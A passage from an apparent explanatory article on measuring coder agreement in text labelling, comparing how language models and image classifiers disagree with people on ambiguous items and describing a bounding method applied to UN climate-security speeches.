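The students were labelling the same 100 texts for the second time, and one of them had written the new rules, so practice may account for some of their improvement. The crowd experiment avoids this problem because the team randomly assigned different workers to the old or new rules. The chance that two workers disagreed fell from 0.42 under the old rules to 0.29 under the new ones, and alpha among workers rose from 0.05 to 0.36. The workers' agreement with the students rose from 60% to 66%, but this increase could be due to chance. Only 10 workers used the old rules and 12 the new ones, so a few unusual people could have affected either group's results.

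In a separate test, the team ran seven models with 64 versions of the instructions, adding or removing one component at a time. Explicit rules for yes, no and borderline cases raised agreement with the students by about three percentage points. Assigning a role such as "expert coder" and using standard label names each added one to two points, and summaries of the study and its data added almost nothing.

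A coding rule can raise agreement without improving measurement. Researchers could get perfect agreement by counting every speech that contains both "climate" and "security", but they would include speeches that mention the two separately and miss a speech about islands lost to rising seas that doesn't use both words. Nakamura and colleagues make the same point about keyword rules, and warn against forcing unclear texts into a category just to raise agreement.

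### When models agree and people don't

Nakamura and colleagues recommend that researchers label a small random sample by hand, then concentrate further checking on texts where models disagree. This saves work, but it misses ambiguous texts on which all the models give the same answer. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared eight image classifiers with people on small photographs of animals and vehicles and on pictures of facial expressions, and found that ambiguous images on which the models agreed were common.

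| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| People who labelled each image | 51 | 10 at most |
| People disagreed | 64% | 72% |
| Models disagreed | 16% | 44% |
| People disagreed but models were unanimous | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| Models unanimous where people agreed | 93% | 81% |
| Models unanimous where people disagreed | 78% | 46% |

The figure for photographs exaggerates the problem. People were counted as disagreeing on a photograph if just one of the 51 gave a different answer, whereas only eight models had to agree. If each person mislabelled 2% of the photographs at random, 64% of the photographs would have at least one wrong label, which is the share observed. Some of the disagreement was not random, since people tended to confuse similar animals such as cats and dogs, but most of it was slight. Comparing the models with eight people drawn at random for each photograph would have been a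 fairer test.

The comparison is more even for the faces, with up to ten people against eight models. The models were still unanimous on almost half of the images that divided people. In most of those cases they chose the majority label, so an accuracy test would have counted them as right and hidden the disagreement among people.

Singh and Pakrashi attribute this to the training. The models learned from images with a single label each, so the training data contained no evidence that people might see the same image differently. The language models in the political study came from several developers and worked from written rules, so they could differ more.

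The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Models disagreed on 22% of the photographs that divided people and 7% of the others. Disagreement among the language models also roughly tripled on texts that split the students, although the two studies measured disagreement differently. In both studies, disagreement among models is a useful warning that an item is ambiguous, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the item is clear.

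Better models may not be better at warning that people would disagree about a text. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models what share of people would give a text a certain label, such as "hate speech". On texts that strongly divided people, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers came closer to the real split than their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons.

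### Bounds for texts without a single answer

Some texts stay ambiguous however good the rules are. Nakamura and colleagues propose calculating the result twice, once with every ambiguous text labelled "no" and once with every one labelled "yes". Suppose 100 of 1,000 speeches are ambiguous and 270 of the other 900 are about climate security. The share of speeches about climate security is then between 27% and 37%.

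Researchers can't read every text to find the ambiguous ones, so the method counts the texts on which models disagree and corrects that count with a random sample. Suppose models disagree on 60 of 1,000 speeches, which gives a first estimate of 60. A person then reads 200 speeches chosen at random and judges 20 of them ambiguous, while the models disagreed on only 12 of the 200. The sample is a fifth of the collection, so the difference of eight is multiplied by five, and the corrected estimate is 100. Because the sample is random, it also includes ambiguous texts on which the models agreed.

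The simplest version assumes that the labels on the other texts are right, so a mistake that every model makes on a clear text would still distort the result. An extended version lets reviewers correct such labels in the random sample. Someone must still judge which texts are ambiguous. Nakamura and colleagues advise counting a text as ambiguous whenever another label is defensible.

They tried the extended method on 4,525 passages about climate change from United Nations speeches. The original study had found that permanent members of the Security Council were more likely than other states to present climate change as a security issue, and small island states less likely. The team reviewed 200 random passages and judged 24 ambiguous, even with improved rules. Standard methods, which give each passage one correct label, produced fairly precise estimates of the differences between states.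 When the team used the bounds instead, the ambiguous passages alone could reverse the sign of an estimate.

The wide bounds are a worst case. Reaching them requires labeling each ambiguous passage in whichever way pushes the estimate furthest in one direction, for example by answering yes mostly for some countries and no mostly for others. A reader who applied one standard to every country would be unlikely to do this, so the bounds don't refute the original finding. They do show that the finding could depend on how coders label the ambiguous passages, which make up about one in eight.
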